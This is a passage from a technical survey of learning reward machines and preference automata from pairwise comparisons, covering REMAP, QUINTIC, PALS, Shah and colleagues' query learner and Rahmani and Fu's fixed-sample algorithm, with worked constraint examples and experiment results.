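REMAP's teacher ranks two sequences by the last reward of each. A person who watches two episodes may instead rank them by everything the agent earned. This total, discounted or not, is also what a reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise. The two rankings already disagree on the machine for *a\*b*:

| Sequence | Rewards in order | Last output | Total |
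|---|---|---|---|
| ε | none | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *ab* | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *ba* | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *bab* | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence *b* ranks above *ba* by last output, because HALT gives a reward of 0. The two tie by total reward, because the agent received 1 in both. Discounting changes the ranking again. If each step multiplies the reward by another factor of 0.9, starting with the first event, *b* has a total of 0.9 and *ab* has 0.81, so the teacher ranks *b* above *ab* even though both end with the same reward.

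REMAP fails if the teacher compares sequences by total reward but checks machines by their last output. In the run on *a\*b*, the learner finds that *b*, *ba* and *bb* tie, and proposes a two-state machine that outputs 1 forever after the first *b*. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample *ba* and the value 0. Every sequence in the class of *b* must then have output 0, but ε ranks below that class and would need a lower output, and no output is lower than 0. The solver finds no solution, and REMAP stops without a machine.

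### A table of totals may never close

If the teacher instead uses totals for everything, including the check and the value it gives with a counterexample, REMAP treats the total as the output of a Moore machine. This works for *a\*b*, where two states are enough because the total is 0 until the first *b* and 1 from then on.

Comparing total reward does not work for a reward machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 for each *b* and 0 for each *a*. The totals of ε, *b*, *bb* and *bbb* are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The row of *b* differs from the row of ε, so the learner adds *b* to $S$. The row of *bb* differs from both, so the learner adds *bb*, and so on. The table never closes, so the learner never submits a machine. Choosing different rows would not help, because a finite Moore machine has finitely many outputs and the total here has infinitely many values.

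A finite Moore machine can compute a reward machine's undiscounted total reward if and only if that total takes finitely many values. If the reward machine has $n$ states and the total takes $K$ values, a Moore machine that stores the current state and the total so far needs at most $nK$ states. The total takes finitely many values if and only if the rewards around every reachable cycle add up to zero. This holds for a task that gives one reward and then ends, but not for a patrol task that gives a reward for every round.

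### Learning the total when it takes few values

If the totals take finitely many values, the learner can recover the rewards from them. The reward for event $\sigma$ after sequence $s$ is the total of $s \cdot \sigma$ minus the total of $s$. The learner therefore keeps the states and transitions of the Moore machine and labels each transition with the output of the new state minus the output of the old one. For *a\*b* this gives 1 on the first *b* and 0 everywhere else. Neither paper by Hsiung and colleagues describes this method, but it follows directly from the definitions.

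The Moore machine for the total reward can be much larger than the reward machine. Take a task that lasts $m$ events, in which an *a* at step $i$ gives a reward of $2^{i-1}$ and a *b* gives 0. The reward machine needs only $m+1$ states to count the steps. After $m$ events there are $2^m$ possible totals, and the smallest Moore machine for the total has $2^{m+1}-1$ states. For $m = 10$, this is 2,047 states instead of 11. REMAP's query bound is still polynomial, but in the number of states in the larger machine.

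If the teacher gives only comparisons, the learner knows the totals only up to a strictly increasing change, as with last outputs, but this does less harm here. Suppose the learner uses $h(V(s))$ in place of the true total $V(s)$, where $h$ is strictly increasing. The recovered rewards along $s$ then add up to $h(V(s)) - h(V(ε))$, which ranks complete episodes in the same order as $V$. In a deterministic environment, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum therefore picks an episode with the highest true total. The unknown spacing between rewards in the earlier two-route example is not a problem here, because the teacher ranks the two routes directly.

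When outcomes are random, the spacing between totals matters again. Suppose one route gives a total reward of 1 for certain and another gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. The second is better because it averages 1.5. A learner that knows only the order of the three totals could label them 0, 2 and 3, and the agent would then choose the first route. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) likewise conclude that, for reward learning in general, error-free comparisons of trajectories give only ordinal information, which is not enough in stochastic environments.

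They also analyse two richer kinds of answer. In the first, the teacher compares lotteries, such as a guaranteed total of 1 against a coin toss between 0 and 3. These answers determine the totals up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. In the second, the teacher makes mistakes more often when two totals are close. With unlimited repetitions, the learner can work out the size of each gap from the error rate, so this teacher gives more information than one who makes no mistakes. The learner must know exactly how the error rate depends on the gap.

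Comparisons can also reveal more when sequences may be arbitrarily long. If *a* always gives reward $x > 0$ and *b* always gives $y > 0$, comparing $p$ *a*'s with $q$ *b*'s shows whether $px > qy$. Enough such comparisons give the ratio of the two rewards to any precision, but not their common scale. Skalse and colleagues find that in some environments a ranking of all possible partial trajectories determines the rewards except for their scale, while in others the ranking stays the same under any order-preserving change to the rewards that keeps 0 at 0.

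### Recovering a single reward from totals

The counting machine defeats a table of totals, but it is easy to learn if the table holds rewards instead. For a non-empty sequence $x$, write $x^-$ for $x$ without its last event and $r(x)$ for the reward on that event. Then

$$r(x) = V(x) - V(x^-).$$

A learner that can ask for totals as numbers gets each table entry from two queries and can run L* unchanged.

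A learner can also work with the totals themselves by learning a weighted automaton, which keeps a list of numbers and applies a linear map to it at each event, so it can count without limit. In the table of totals for the counting machine, with columns ε and *b*, the rows of ε, *b* and *bb* are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The third row is twice the second minus the first, so a learner that accepts linear combinations of known rows finds the table closed. *Learning Weighted Automata over Number Rings, Concretely and Categorically* (2025) restates the known result that this kind of learning takes polynomial time over a field, such as the rational numbers, when the teacher returns values.

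Comparing $x$ with $x^-$ reveals the sign of the last reward but not its size. The last reward was positive if $x$ ranks above $x^-$, and 0 if they tie. When the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, this answers a membership query, so a learner that compares totals can run L* with one comparison per sequence, and both *a\*b* and the counting machine become easy to learn. One comparison is also enough whenever there is at most one positive and one negative reward. The difficult case is a set of rewards with two different values of the same sign, such as 0, 1 and 5.

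### How QUINTIC represents comparisons of totals

Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas built QUINTIC for this harder case. It is the successor of REMAP and learns a quantitative automaton, which is a Moore machine together with a rule that combines the outputs along a sequence into one value. Hsiung and colleagues (2024) support four rules:

| Rule | Value of a non-empty sequence $x$ | Value of ε |
|---|---|---|
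| Sum | $V(x^-) + r(x)$ | 0 |
| Discounted sum | $V(x^-) + \gamma^{\lvert x\rvert}\, r(x)$ | 0 |
| Product | $V(x^-) \cdot r(x)$ | 1 |
| Classification | $r(x)$ | $r(ε)$ |

Classification is REMAP's last-output ranking. The learner knows which rule the teacher uses.

As in REMAP, each cell of the table holds a variable for the output of the state that the sequence reaches. The difference is in the constraints. If the teacher says that *b* ranks above *aa*, the learner records

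$$v_b > v_a + v_{aa}$$

for sums, $\gamma v_b > \gamma v_a + \gamma^2 v_{aa}$ for discounted sums and $v_b > v_a \cdot v_{aa}$ for products. Each value depends on the outputs of all the prefixes, so every prefix of a sequence in the table must have a variable too. The set of prefixes $S$ already satisfies this. For the suffixes, the learner adds all the prefixes of a new suffix to $E$ along with the suffix itself. In the Coffee task, for example, the suffix *co* brings in *c* as a fourth column, and the number of different sequences rises from 27 to 34.

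A tie between two totals no longer means that two variables are equal. If *b* ties with *aa*, the learner knows only that $v_b = v_a + v_{aa}$. This is why QUINTIC cannot use REMAP's greedy unification. To compare two individual rewards, it needs several answers at once. For sums,

$$r(x) - r(y) = \bigl[V(x) - V(y)\bigr] - \bigl[V(x^-) - V(y^-)\bigr].$$

Two comparisons give the signs of the two brackets. If the signs are opposite, or at least one bracket is zero, the learner knows which reward is larger or that they are equal. If both brackets are positive or both are negative, the result depends on their sizes, which comparisons do not show. The learner then finds the signs of $r(x)$ and $r(y)$ by comparing $x$ with $x^-$ and $y$ with $y^-$. If both rewards are positive or both are negative, the learner still cannot tell whether they are equal or which is larger.

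For discounted sums, the brackets help only if $x$ and $y$ have the same length, because otherwise the two rewards are discounted differently and the learner has only the signs. QUINTIC also applies the rules for sums to products, with 1 in place of 0. This is sound if all outputs are positive. If an output is 0, every later product is 0, and the resulting ties give no information about later outputs, but the rules would still treat those outputs as equal.

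### Guessing the open equalities

The closed and consistent checks require deciding whether the variables in every pair are equal, so the learner has to guess for the undecided pairs. It uses a MaxSMT solver, which finds a solution that satisfies all the required constraints and as many optional ones as possible. The required constraints are the teacher's comparisons and the rule that each variable takes one of the possible outputs. The optional constraints make the two variables in each undecided pair equal, because more equal variables usually mean more equal rows, and therefore fewer states.

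Hsiung and colleagues (2024) also test a second objective, which the solver optimises first. It ranks guesses that would make the table both closed and consistent highest, then guesses that would make it closed but not consistent, then all others. Within each group, guesses that give the table more pairs of equal rows rank higher.

Variables with the same guessed value form a class, and the learner writes one representative for each class into the table. If the table is closed and consistent, the learner builds a reward machine from it. Otherwise it adds a prefix or a suffix as L* does, asks the teacher for the new comparisons and guesses again. Later guesses must agree with the earlier ones.

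### A small constraint set worked by hand

To illustrate the constraints, Hsiung and colleagues (2024) use a machine with four states, named here by their outputs 0, 1, 3 and 5. The machine starts in state 0, where *a* leads to state 1 and *b* to state 3. In state 1, *a* stays and *b* leads to state 3. In state 3, both events lead to state 5, where the machine remains. The teacher ranks sequences by the undiscounted sum of their outputs, which is 0 for ε, 1 for *a*, 2 for *aa*, 3 for *b*, 4 for *ab* and 8 for both *ba* and *bb*.

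The learner sees only the order. With ε, *a* and *b* in $S$ and just ε in $E$, its constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}
&v_a > 0, \qquad v_{aa} > 0, \qquad v_b > v_a + v_{aa},\\
&v_a + v_{ab} > v_b, \qquad v_b + v_{ba} > v_a + v_{ab}, \qquad v_{ba} = v_{bb}.
\end{aligned}$$

The rules above determine 4 of the 15 pairwise comparisons among the six variables, namely $v_b > v_a$, $v_{ab} > v_{aa}$, $v_b > v_{aa}$ and $v_{ba} = v_{bb}$. The other 11 are still undetermined.

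Six variables with four possible outputs have 4,096 assignments. Only ten satisfy the constraints. Since $v_a$ and $v_{aa}$ are at least 1, $v_b$ must be 3 or 5, and the rest follows case by case:

| $v_a$ | $v_{aa}$ | $v_b$ | $v_{ab}$ | $v_{ba}$, $v_{bb}$ | Total of *ba* | Open pairs made equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
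| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The second row is the correct one, but it makes only two open pairs equal. The solver selects the first or fifth row instead, because each makes six equal. Both rows put *a* and *aa* in one class and *b*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* in another. The observation table is then closed and consistent, and the learner derives three states from it.

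The learner submits the version with outputs 0, 1 and 3. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample *ba*, whose total reward is 8, while the machine gives 6. With strong feedback, the learner records $v_b + v_{ba} = 8$. Under its guess the two variables are equal, so each would have to be 4. Since 4 is not a possible output, the guess is wrong. With weak feedback, the learner records only that the total is not 6, and submits the version with outputs 0, 1 and 5 before giving up on the guess.

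Suppose the learner added *a* to $S$ before *b*. Before the table had *ba* or *bb*, it guessed that *a* equals *aa* and *b* equals *ab*. It keeps that guess and withdraws only the latest one. Of the five assignments in which *ba* has total 8, two agree with the earlier guess, and both correctly put *ba* and *bb* in a class of their own.

The learner has also added the counterexample *ba* to $S$, which brings in *baa* and *bab*. The teacher says that these two tie and rank above everything else, so the learner knows only that they share a positive reward. That reward can be 1, 3 or 5, and the rewards of *b* and *ba* can be 3 and 5 or 5 and 3. That leaves six possible machines, all with four states, and the teacher accepts the one with rewards 3, 5 and 5.

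### Backtracking and iterative deepening

The learner first checks that a symbolic hypothesis fits the feedback from all earlier counterexamples. A different hypothesis sends the same counterexample through different states, so the learner must translate the recorded total into a new equation each time. It then submits machines with concrete outputs, one after another, until the teacher accepts one or no fitting machine is left. If none is left, it backtracks, adds the prefixes of the counterexamples to the table and guesses again.

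The learner cannot permanently rule out a failed guess. In the first table for *a\*b*, every equality is correct, but the two-state machine is wrong because the table lacks the column for the suffix *b*, which separates ε from *ba*. If the learner banned those equalities forever, it could never find the target. QUINTIC therefore bans a failed guess only until the table has more variables than it had when the guess failed. Once the learner has banned every guess for a table of the current size, it must enlarge the table by adding the shortest missing sequence.

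A wrong guess can also lead the learner to extend the table forever, because each extension may expose another failed check and require another guess. To prevent this, QUINTIC limits the number of consecutive guesses. If no series of guesses within the limit leads to the right machine, it raises the limit by one and starts again. This is iterative deepening, a standard way to search a tree with infinitely long branches. Hsiung and colleagues (2024) found that without it, the learner never stopped on some targets with products.

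### What QUINTIC guarantees

Hsiung and colleagues (2024) prove in two theorems that QUINTIC searches the space of automata completely and that the machine it returns is minimal. They also claim that it always terminates with the correct machine, but give no separate theorem for this.

The claim is plausible. Each step has finitely many possible guesses, because the table has finitely many variables and each takes one of finitely many outputs. One series of guesses contains only true equalities. With those guesses, the table has the same equal rows as L*'s table, so it needs only finitely many extensions. Some limit is therefore large enough for the search to reach the target. As in REMAP, any machine the teacher accepts is correct.

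The proof of minimality relies on iterative deepening, which finds the shortest series of guesses that ends in the target. When the teacher compares total rewards, a more direct argument works. Once the teacher has accepted a machine on all totals, its outputs must be the true rewards, since each reward is the difference of two totals. If the learner gave different classes different outputs, then different rows stand for different states, and no smaller machine can be correct. This holds whichever series of guesses the learner followed.

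These guarantees need almost everything REMAP needs, including exact ties, a ranking of every pair of sequences, a known finite set of outputs and an exact equivalence check, though weak feedback is enough. The learner must also know how the teacher combines rewards. If the teacher discounts and the learner assumes a plain sum, the constraints are false. The recursive rules also require the initial state to output 0 for sums and 1 for products. The paper gives no version of the guarantees for random tests in place of the exact check.

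REMAP's polynomial query bound does not carry over to QUINTIC, and Hsiung and colleagues (2024) give no other bound. In REMAP, every rejection permanently adds a state or reveals an output. In QUINTIC, a rejection may show only that one guess was wrong, and backtracking can discard states the learner had already separated. With $p$ outputs and $k$ variables there are $p^k$ assignments, and the proofs do not limit how many are consistent with the comparisons. The solver's work also grows. Sums and discounted sums with a known discount factor lead to linear inequalities, but products lead to polynomial ones, which take more computation to solve.

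The proofs leave open whether a different learner could succeed with polynomially many comparisons of totals. This is clearly possible for some targets. In the four-state example, a run of $k$ *a*'s has total $k$. A learner that knew this could find any sequence's total by binary search, comparing the sequence with such runs, and then run L* on the differences between totals. But it would first have to discover suitable reference sequences, and not every machine has them. Numerical answers also do not guarantee termination for every kind of automaton. *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a learner that also relies on a solver and whose teacher gives the exact value of any sequence, yet it promises a minimal automaton only if the algorithm terminates.

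## Learners that mix comparisons with labels or let the teacher change

REMAP assumes a teacher who ranks sequences only by their outputs, never changes the ranking, and answers any question the learner chooses. Three later designs each drop one of these assumptions. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) accepts rankings that depend on more than the output, and lets the learner ask for a label when a comparison gives too little information. *PALS* (Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues) changes the source of preferences during learning. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) learns from a fixed set of comparisons without asking questions.

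### Membership-respecting preferences

Shah and colleagues want to learn which sequences are acceptable, so the target is a language with two labels, as in Angluin's original setting. The learner can ask for the label of one sequence or for a comparison of two. The teacher can answer a comparison by saying that the first sequence ranks higher, the second ranks higher, they tie, or they are incomparable.

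Let $\varphi(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is acceptable and 0 if not, and write $x \preceq y$ if $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. The ranking must be transitive, but it need not cover every pair. Shah and colleagues call it membership-respecting if

$$x \preceq y \implies \varphi(x) \le \varphi(y).$$

So an unacceptable sequence never ranks above or equal to an acceptable one. The table shows which labels remain possible after each answer, and what the same answer means when it comes from REMAP's teacher and there are two outputs.

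| Answer | Possible labels of $x$ and $y$ | With REMAP's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ ranks higher | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| tie | 0 and 0, 1 and 1 | 0 and 0, 1 and 1 |
| incomparable | all four combinations | does not occur |

A tie still proves that the labels are equal, but a strict preference no longer proves that they differ. A strict preference for $y$ over $x$ proves only that if $x$ is acceptable, so is $y$, and if $y$ is unacceptable, so is $x$.

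In the Coffee task, for example, a person might rank *c* above ε because the agent has fetched the coffee, and *co* above both. REMAP would create three classes for two outputs, so its solver would find no solution. Under the weaker rule, four of the eight possible labellings remain. If the learner asks about *c* and is told that it is unacceptable, it can infer that ε is too, but it still has to ask about *co*.

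This method's definition lets the teacher rank sequences by more than their class, although Hsiung and colleagues (2024) write that the method, like REMAP, ranks them only by class. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, for example, the teacher ranks unacceptable strings by how long they take to reach a state from which no continuation is acceptable.

The broader definition also covers some comparisons of total reward. If the teacher ranks sequences by their totals, the ranking respects the language of all sequences with a total of at least 3. For the machine that gives a reward of 1 for each *b*, a four-state automaton recognises this language, but REMAP's table of totals never closes. The learner finds out only whether a total is at least 3, which may be all a user needs.

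Comparisons alone cannot identify the target language, because every ranking is consistent with both the empty language and the language of all sequences. If the teacher ranks every pair, though, the learner can label a given list of sequences with a few membership queries. It sorts the list and finds the boundary between members and non-members by binary search, which takes at most ten queries for a thousand sequences.

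### Choosing between a label and a comparison

The learner of Shah and colleagues keeps every language that fits the answers so far as a candidate. After each answer it discards the candidates that no longer fit, until one is left. To decide what to ask, it needs a price $a$ for a membership query and a price $b$ for a preference query. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks two remaining candidates and up to four sequences that tell them apart.
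2. Among these sequences, it finds the membership query and the preference query that leave the fewest candidates after the least helpful answer.
3. Two rules, called experts, each assign a probability to the two queries. One uses the worst-case loss of each query and ignores the answer "incomparable". The other uses the average loss of that type of query so far.
4. A bandit algorithm, which learns from past losses which expert to trust, picks an expert and draws the query from that expert's probabilities.

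The second expert is there because comparisons can save many labels if the teacher ranks everything, but waste effort if nearly all answers are "incomparable".

The loss of a query with price $c$ is

$$\frac{c}{\max(a,b)} \cdot \frac{\text{candidates left after the answer}}{\text{candidates before}}.$$

With this formula, the second expert can favour comparisons that eliminate no candidates over labels that halve the candidates whenever a label costs more than twice as much as a comparison. For example, if a label costs four times as much, a label that halves the candidates has a loss of $1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$, while a comparison that eliminates none has a loss of $0.25 \cdot 1 = 0.25$.

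If the set of candidates is finite and contains the target, the learner still identifies the target and terminates after finitely many queries with probability 1. The losses lie between 0 and 1, and the experts convert them to probabilities with a softmax function, so the chance of a membership query never falls below some positive value. Each membership query that separates two candidates eliminates at least one of them.

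This guarantee is much weaker than REMAP's because it gives no useful bound on the number of queries. With two events and four states, there are $4^8 \cdot 2^4 \approx 1$ million ways to fill in an automaton, and the argument shows only that the learner will eventually work through the different languages among them.

If the learner doesn't know the target's size, it starts with the smallest automata and moves to larger ones when none fits. For this case, Shah and colleagues also assume an equivalence check. If the check is exact and the answers are correct, the learner finds the exact language. It is approximate only if random tests replace the check, as they usually must in practice. Hsiung and colleagues, however, describe learners of this type as approximate, in contrast to REMAP.

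### How the search finds a candidate automaton

To find a candidate with $k$ states, Shah and colleagues build a prefix tree, which has one node for each prefix of a sequence the learner has asked about. The learner has to assign each node to one of the $k$ states so that nodes in the same state still share a state after the same next event. Shah and colleagues encode this as a graph colouring problem with $k$ colours, write it as a Boolean formula and pass it to a SAT solver.

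Hsiung and colleagues (2024) call this a passive method based on state merging. Nodes with the same colour do merge into one state, but a satisfiability solver chooses the merges. It considers them all together and can revise any of them, whereas classic state-merging algorithms fix one merge at a time. This step is passive because it uses only the answers already collected, but the learner as a whole chooses its own questions.

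The comparisons enter as extra constraints. Let $x_{w,j}$ be true if sequence $w$ ends in state $j$, and let $z_j$ be true if state $j$ is accepting. If $v$ ranks above $w$, then for all states $i$ and $j$,

$$(x_{w,j} \land x_{v,i}) \implies (z_j \implies z_i).$$

A tie adds the same constraint in both directions. With four states, each strict preference adds 12 constraints that are not trivially true. None of them forces $v$ and $w$ into different states, because both may be acceptable.

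The solver also helps the learner recover from wrong answers, which REMAP cannot do. If no automaton of any allowed size fits the answers, the solver can return a set of answers that contradict each other, and the learner drops them and continues. For example, if the teacher correctly labels *co* acceptable and *c* unacceptable but wrongly ranks *c* above *co*, a learner that drops all three answers loses two correct labels and has to ask again. A wrong answer stays in place until a later answer contradicts it. Shah and colleagues suggest a final round of random tests, which would make the result probably approximately correct.

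### A preference oracle that changes

PALS extends L* to games. Its hypothesis is a policy, a set of rules for the agent's moves, instead of a reward machine. The learner starts with a preference oracle, which answers comparisons, and a safety specification in linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another over time. For example, the specification can require that the agent never enters a lava cell. Fishell and colleagues let both the hypothesis and the oracle change as queries accumulate.

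Two mechanisms produce the changes. In the audit stage, Monte Carlo tree search looks for deviations from the current policy that the oracle prefers, simulating many possible continuations and spending most of its effort on the promising ones. The second mechanism is a shield, which in reinforcement learning usually blocks unsafe actions while the agent is running. In PALS, the shield instead patches the oracle whenever the hypothesis violates the specification.

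The audit serves as an equivalence query, since a preferred deviation is a counterexample to the policy. It may miss a counterexample, like the random tests that can replace REMAP's exact check, but it samples promising moves more often than other moves.

REMAP's proofs compare the learner's machine with a single function $f$, so they do not apply when the oracle changes. Suppose that in a version of the Coffee task, *w* means crossing a wet floor, which is on the shortest way to the coffee machine. The oracle prefers short walks, so it ranks *wco* above *co*. If the specification forbids *w*, a patch has to reverse that ranking. Comparisons between sequences without *w* stay valid, but the learner has to repeat the others. If a learner like REMAP had merged *w* with ε because the two tied before the patch, it would also have to undo that merge, because they now belong to different classes.

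"Correct" could then mean at least three different things:

- **Agreement with the final oracle.** If the oracle changes $R$ times and a learner such as REMAP starts again after each change, its bound applies to each period separately. It needs at most $(R+1)(n+|\Sigma^O|-1)$ equivalence queries, where $n$ is the largest number of states that any version requires. Without a limit on $R$, the learner may never finish.
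- **Safety.** The specification stays the same while the oracle changes, so it gives a fixed standard. If the rules of the game are known and it has finitely many positions, a program can check a finite policy exactly by running the policy, the game and an automaton for the specification side by side.
- **Optimal play.** The rules and goal of the game determine which policies are best, whatever the oracle said along the way.

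Fishell and colleagues claim optimality and offer a proof sketch "under modest assumptions on the game structure", which their abstract doesn't spell out. One sufficient condition would be that every revision gives a strictly better policy and the audit never misses an improvement. A game with finitely many positions has finitely many policies that depend only on the position, so a learner restricted to these would then have to stop at the best one.

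A complete proof of optimality would still establish less about the learned machine than L*'s guarantee does. Several policies can be equally good, so the learner finds one of them rather than a unique target, and it may not be the smallest. The policy can also contradict the original oracle's answers, which is intended when the shield overrules a preference for crossing the wet floor. But if a person supplied that preference, the patched oracle no longer represents what the person said.

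### Learning the ranking itself from a fixed sample

Rahmani and Fu learn a ranking instead of a reward, without interacting with the teacher. They represent the ranking as a preference automaton, a Moore machine whose outputs are ranks. The ranks are partially ordered, so two of them may be incomparable. Two sequences tie if they end in states with the same rank, and otherwise compare as their ranks do.

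Their main example is a robot bee that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The user most wants the bee to start with tulips and then pollinate at least one other type. The worst outcomes are pollinating nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Two outcomes fall in between, and the user does not rank them against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids. No reward machine can express this, because its rewards are numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered.

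This learner uses the answer "incomparable" to help identify states, because sequences with incomparable ranks must end in different states. The same answer adds no constraint for the learner of Shah and colleagues.

The input is a finite list of pairs, each marked as a tie, a strict preference or incomparable. Two automata count as equivalent if they produce the same ranking, so the learner needs no numerical values. But it cannot ask questions or submit a machine for checking.

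Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some preference automaton with at most $k$ states fits a given list of comparisons. Checking a proposed automaton is easy because a program only has to run each pair through it. To prove hardness, they start from the NP-complete problem of finding a small automaton that accepts one set of strings and rejects another. They rank every string in the first set above every string in the second, and make strings within each set tie. A preference automaton with $k$ states fits these comparisons exactly when an ordinary automaton with $k$ states solves the original problem. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest preference automaton for every list.

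Their own algorithm is efficient but does not always find the smallest automaton:

1. It groups sequences that ties connect, directly or through other sequences. Each group becomes a rank.
2. It orders the ranks by the strict preferences in the list and whatever follows from them by transitivity.
3. It builds a prefix tree and marks each node with its rank, if it has one.
4. It goes through the nodes from short to long and tries to merge each one with earlier nodes. A merge can force others, because one state cannot have two successors for the same event. If any forced merge would join two different ranks, the algorithm rejects the whole attempt.

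Rahmani and Fu illustrate this with a four-state automaton over *a* and *b*. Sequences with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s share a rank called blue. Sequences with odd numbers of both are green, and all others are orange. Blue and green rank above orange and are incomparable with each other. The algorithm first tries to merge *a* with ε. This would force *aa* into the same state, but *aa* is blue and *a* is orange, so the algorithm rejects the merge. Merging *b* with *a* fails because *ba* is green and *aa* is blue. Merging *aa* with ε succeeds and forces *aab* to join *b*. The final automaton has four states, like the target.

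### When a fixed sample is enough

The algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton if the sample is what Rahmani and Fu call characteristic. There are four conditions:

1. Take the shortest sequence leading to each state of the target, and extend each of these by every event. The sample must contain all the results as prefixes.
2. If one of these shortest sequences and one of the extensions lead to different states, the sample must contain both followed by some common suffix, with a strict preference or an answer of "incomparable" between the two.
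3. Some sequence in the sample must reach each state.
4. Every tie and every strict preference between two sequences in the sample must be in the list or follow from it.

The first two conditions describe the rows and columns of an observation table. In the example above, the required prefixes are ε, *a*, *b*, *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb*, *aba* and *abb*, which are the rows that L* would use with ε, *a*, *b* and *ab* as listed prefixes. L* finds these sequences by asking questions, whereas Rahmani and Fu's algorithm requires a sample that already contains them. For a characteristic sample with total sequence length $m$, their algorithm runs in time $O(m^3|\Sigma|^2 + |S|^3)$, where $\Sigma$ is the set of events and $|S|$ is the number of comparisons.

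An experiment on the bee example tested how often random samples are characteristic, with ten samples of each size. The teacher compared each sequence with a third of the others in one series and with half of them in another.

| Sequences | Characteristic, one third | Correct automaton, one third | Characteristic, one half | Correct automaton, one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
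| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

In the first series, every failure with 300 or more sequences occurred because the fourth condition did not hold. The samples contained the right sequences but too few of the right comparisons. The likely cause is a rank with few members, such as the sequences that contain only tulips. If a sample has four of these and the teacher compares each pair with probability one third, ties connect all four only 28% of the time.

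A well-chosen set of 700 comparisons would be enough to rank 700 sequences completely, with 696 ties connecting the members within the four ranks and four strict preferences ordering the ranks. The random samples of 700 sequences contain about 100,000 comparisons, and in the first series two of the ten samples were still not characteristic.

### What the learner loses by not choosing its questions

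A learner with a fixed sample cannot tell whether its result is correct. It can't check whether the sample is characteristic, because the definition depends on the states of the unknown target, and it has no teacher to reject a wrong machine.

The learner also has to interpret missing answers. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm treats two ranks as incomparable unless the list relates them, and treats two groups as different ranks unless a tie connects them. Adding true comparisons can therefore make the result worse. Suppose we add one true answer to the sample for the four-state automaton: *aa* ranks above *aaa*. No tie connects *aaa* to the orange sequences, so the algorithm gives it a separate rank. Merging *aa* with ε would then force *aaa* to merge with *a*, which has a different rank, so the algorithm rejects a merge that it needs. Any automaton it returns now ranks *a* and *aaa* differently,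 although they tie. Adding new sequences is therefore safe only if they come with enough comparisons to place them.

The learner could avoid this by leaving unrelated groups undecided and using a solver to find the smallest automaton that fits, as Shah and colleagues do. It would then have to solve the NP-complete problem directly.

If a teacher can answer questions, neither problem arises, even when some ranks are incomparable. L* can still run its checks using only ties. Incomparable ranks rule out sorting, but the learner can compare each new sequence with one representative of every rank. The final table for the four-state automaton needs the columns ε and *a* and contains 14 different sequences, so with three ranks this takes at most 42 comparisons. The method would be complete if the teacher rejected a wrong machine by returning a pair of sequences whose relation the machine gets wrong.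 Each rejection should again add at least one state.

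## Experiments with simulated teachers

In the experiments on REMAP, QUINTIC and the learner of Shah and colleagues, the teacher is a program that computes every answer from the target. This makes it easy to measure how many questions a learner asks, how long its solver runs and how often random tests fail to detect a wrong machine. The experiments don't show how a person would answer the same questions.

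### Fourteen tasks with known machines

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from two grid worlds. Four are OfficeWorld tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or patrolling a set of rooms. The other ten are from CraftWorld, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft in which the agent collects materials and makes tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards. Each task already had a reward machine in the literature. The simulated teacher answered queries using a completed Moore version of that machine, with a HALT state.

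Six of the CraftWorld machines were ambiguous because they let the agent collect two materials, *a* and *b*, in either order but did not specify which branch to take if both propositions held at the same step. Hsiung and colleagues added a state for this event, from which one more *a* or *b* leads to the state that normally follows both. An agent that found both materials at once would still have to collect one of them again. If no cell of the grid offers both, no agent reaches the added state, but REMAP must still learn it because the exact check covers all event sequences.

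The teacher answers equivalence queries either exactly or by sampling. The exact version uses a variant of the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for comparing two automata. The sampled version draws random sequences that end after each event with probability 0.2, for a mean length of 5, and each event is equally likely to be any set of propositions. Both versions return each counterexample with its true value.

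Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each task. With exact equivalence queries, it always returned the true machine. The theorems already guarantee this, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation is correct.

### How often random tests let a wrong machine through

With sampled queries, REMAP can stop too early. Hsiung and colleagues measure how often it finds the true machine, up to the names of the states, and report that the fraction of runs that do approaches 1 on all 14 tasks as the number of tests per query grows. Their plots of individual runs cover 25 to 500 tests per query.

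A run counts as successful if the learned machine gives the right output for every sequence in a large test set. Some test sequences are random, like the teacher's. The rest follow paths in the original reward machine, so they cover stages of the task that random sequences rarely reach. There are about 36,000 test sequences for each of the first four tasks in either world, and between 1.4 and 24.6 million for the other six. A wrong machine could still pass, so the reported share of successful runs is an upper estimate. The exact check was available and would have ruled this out.

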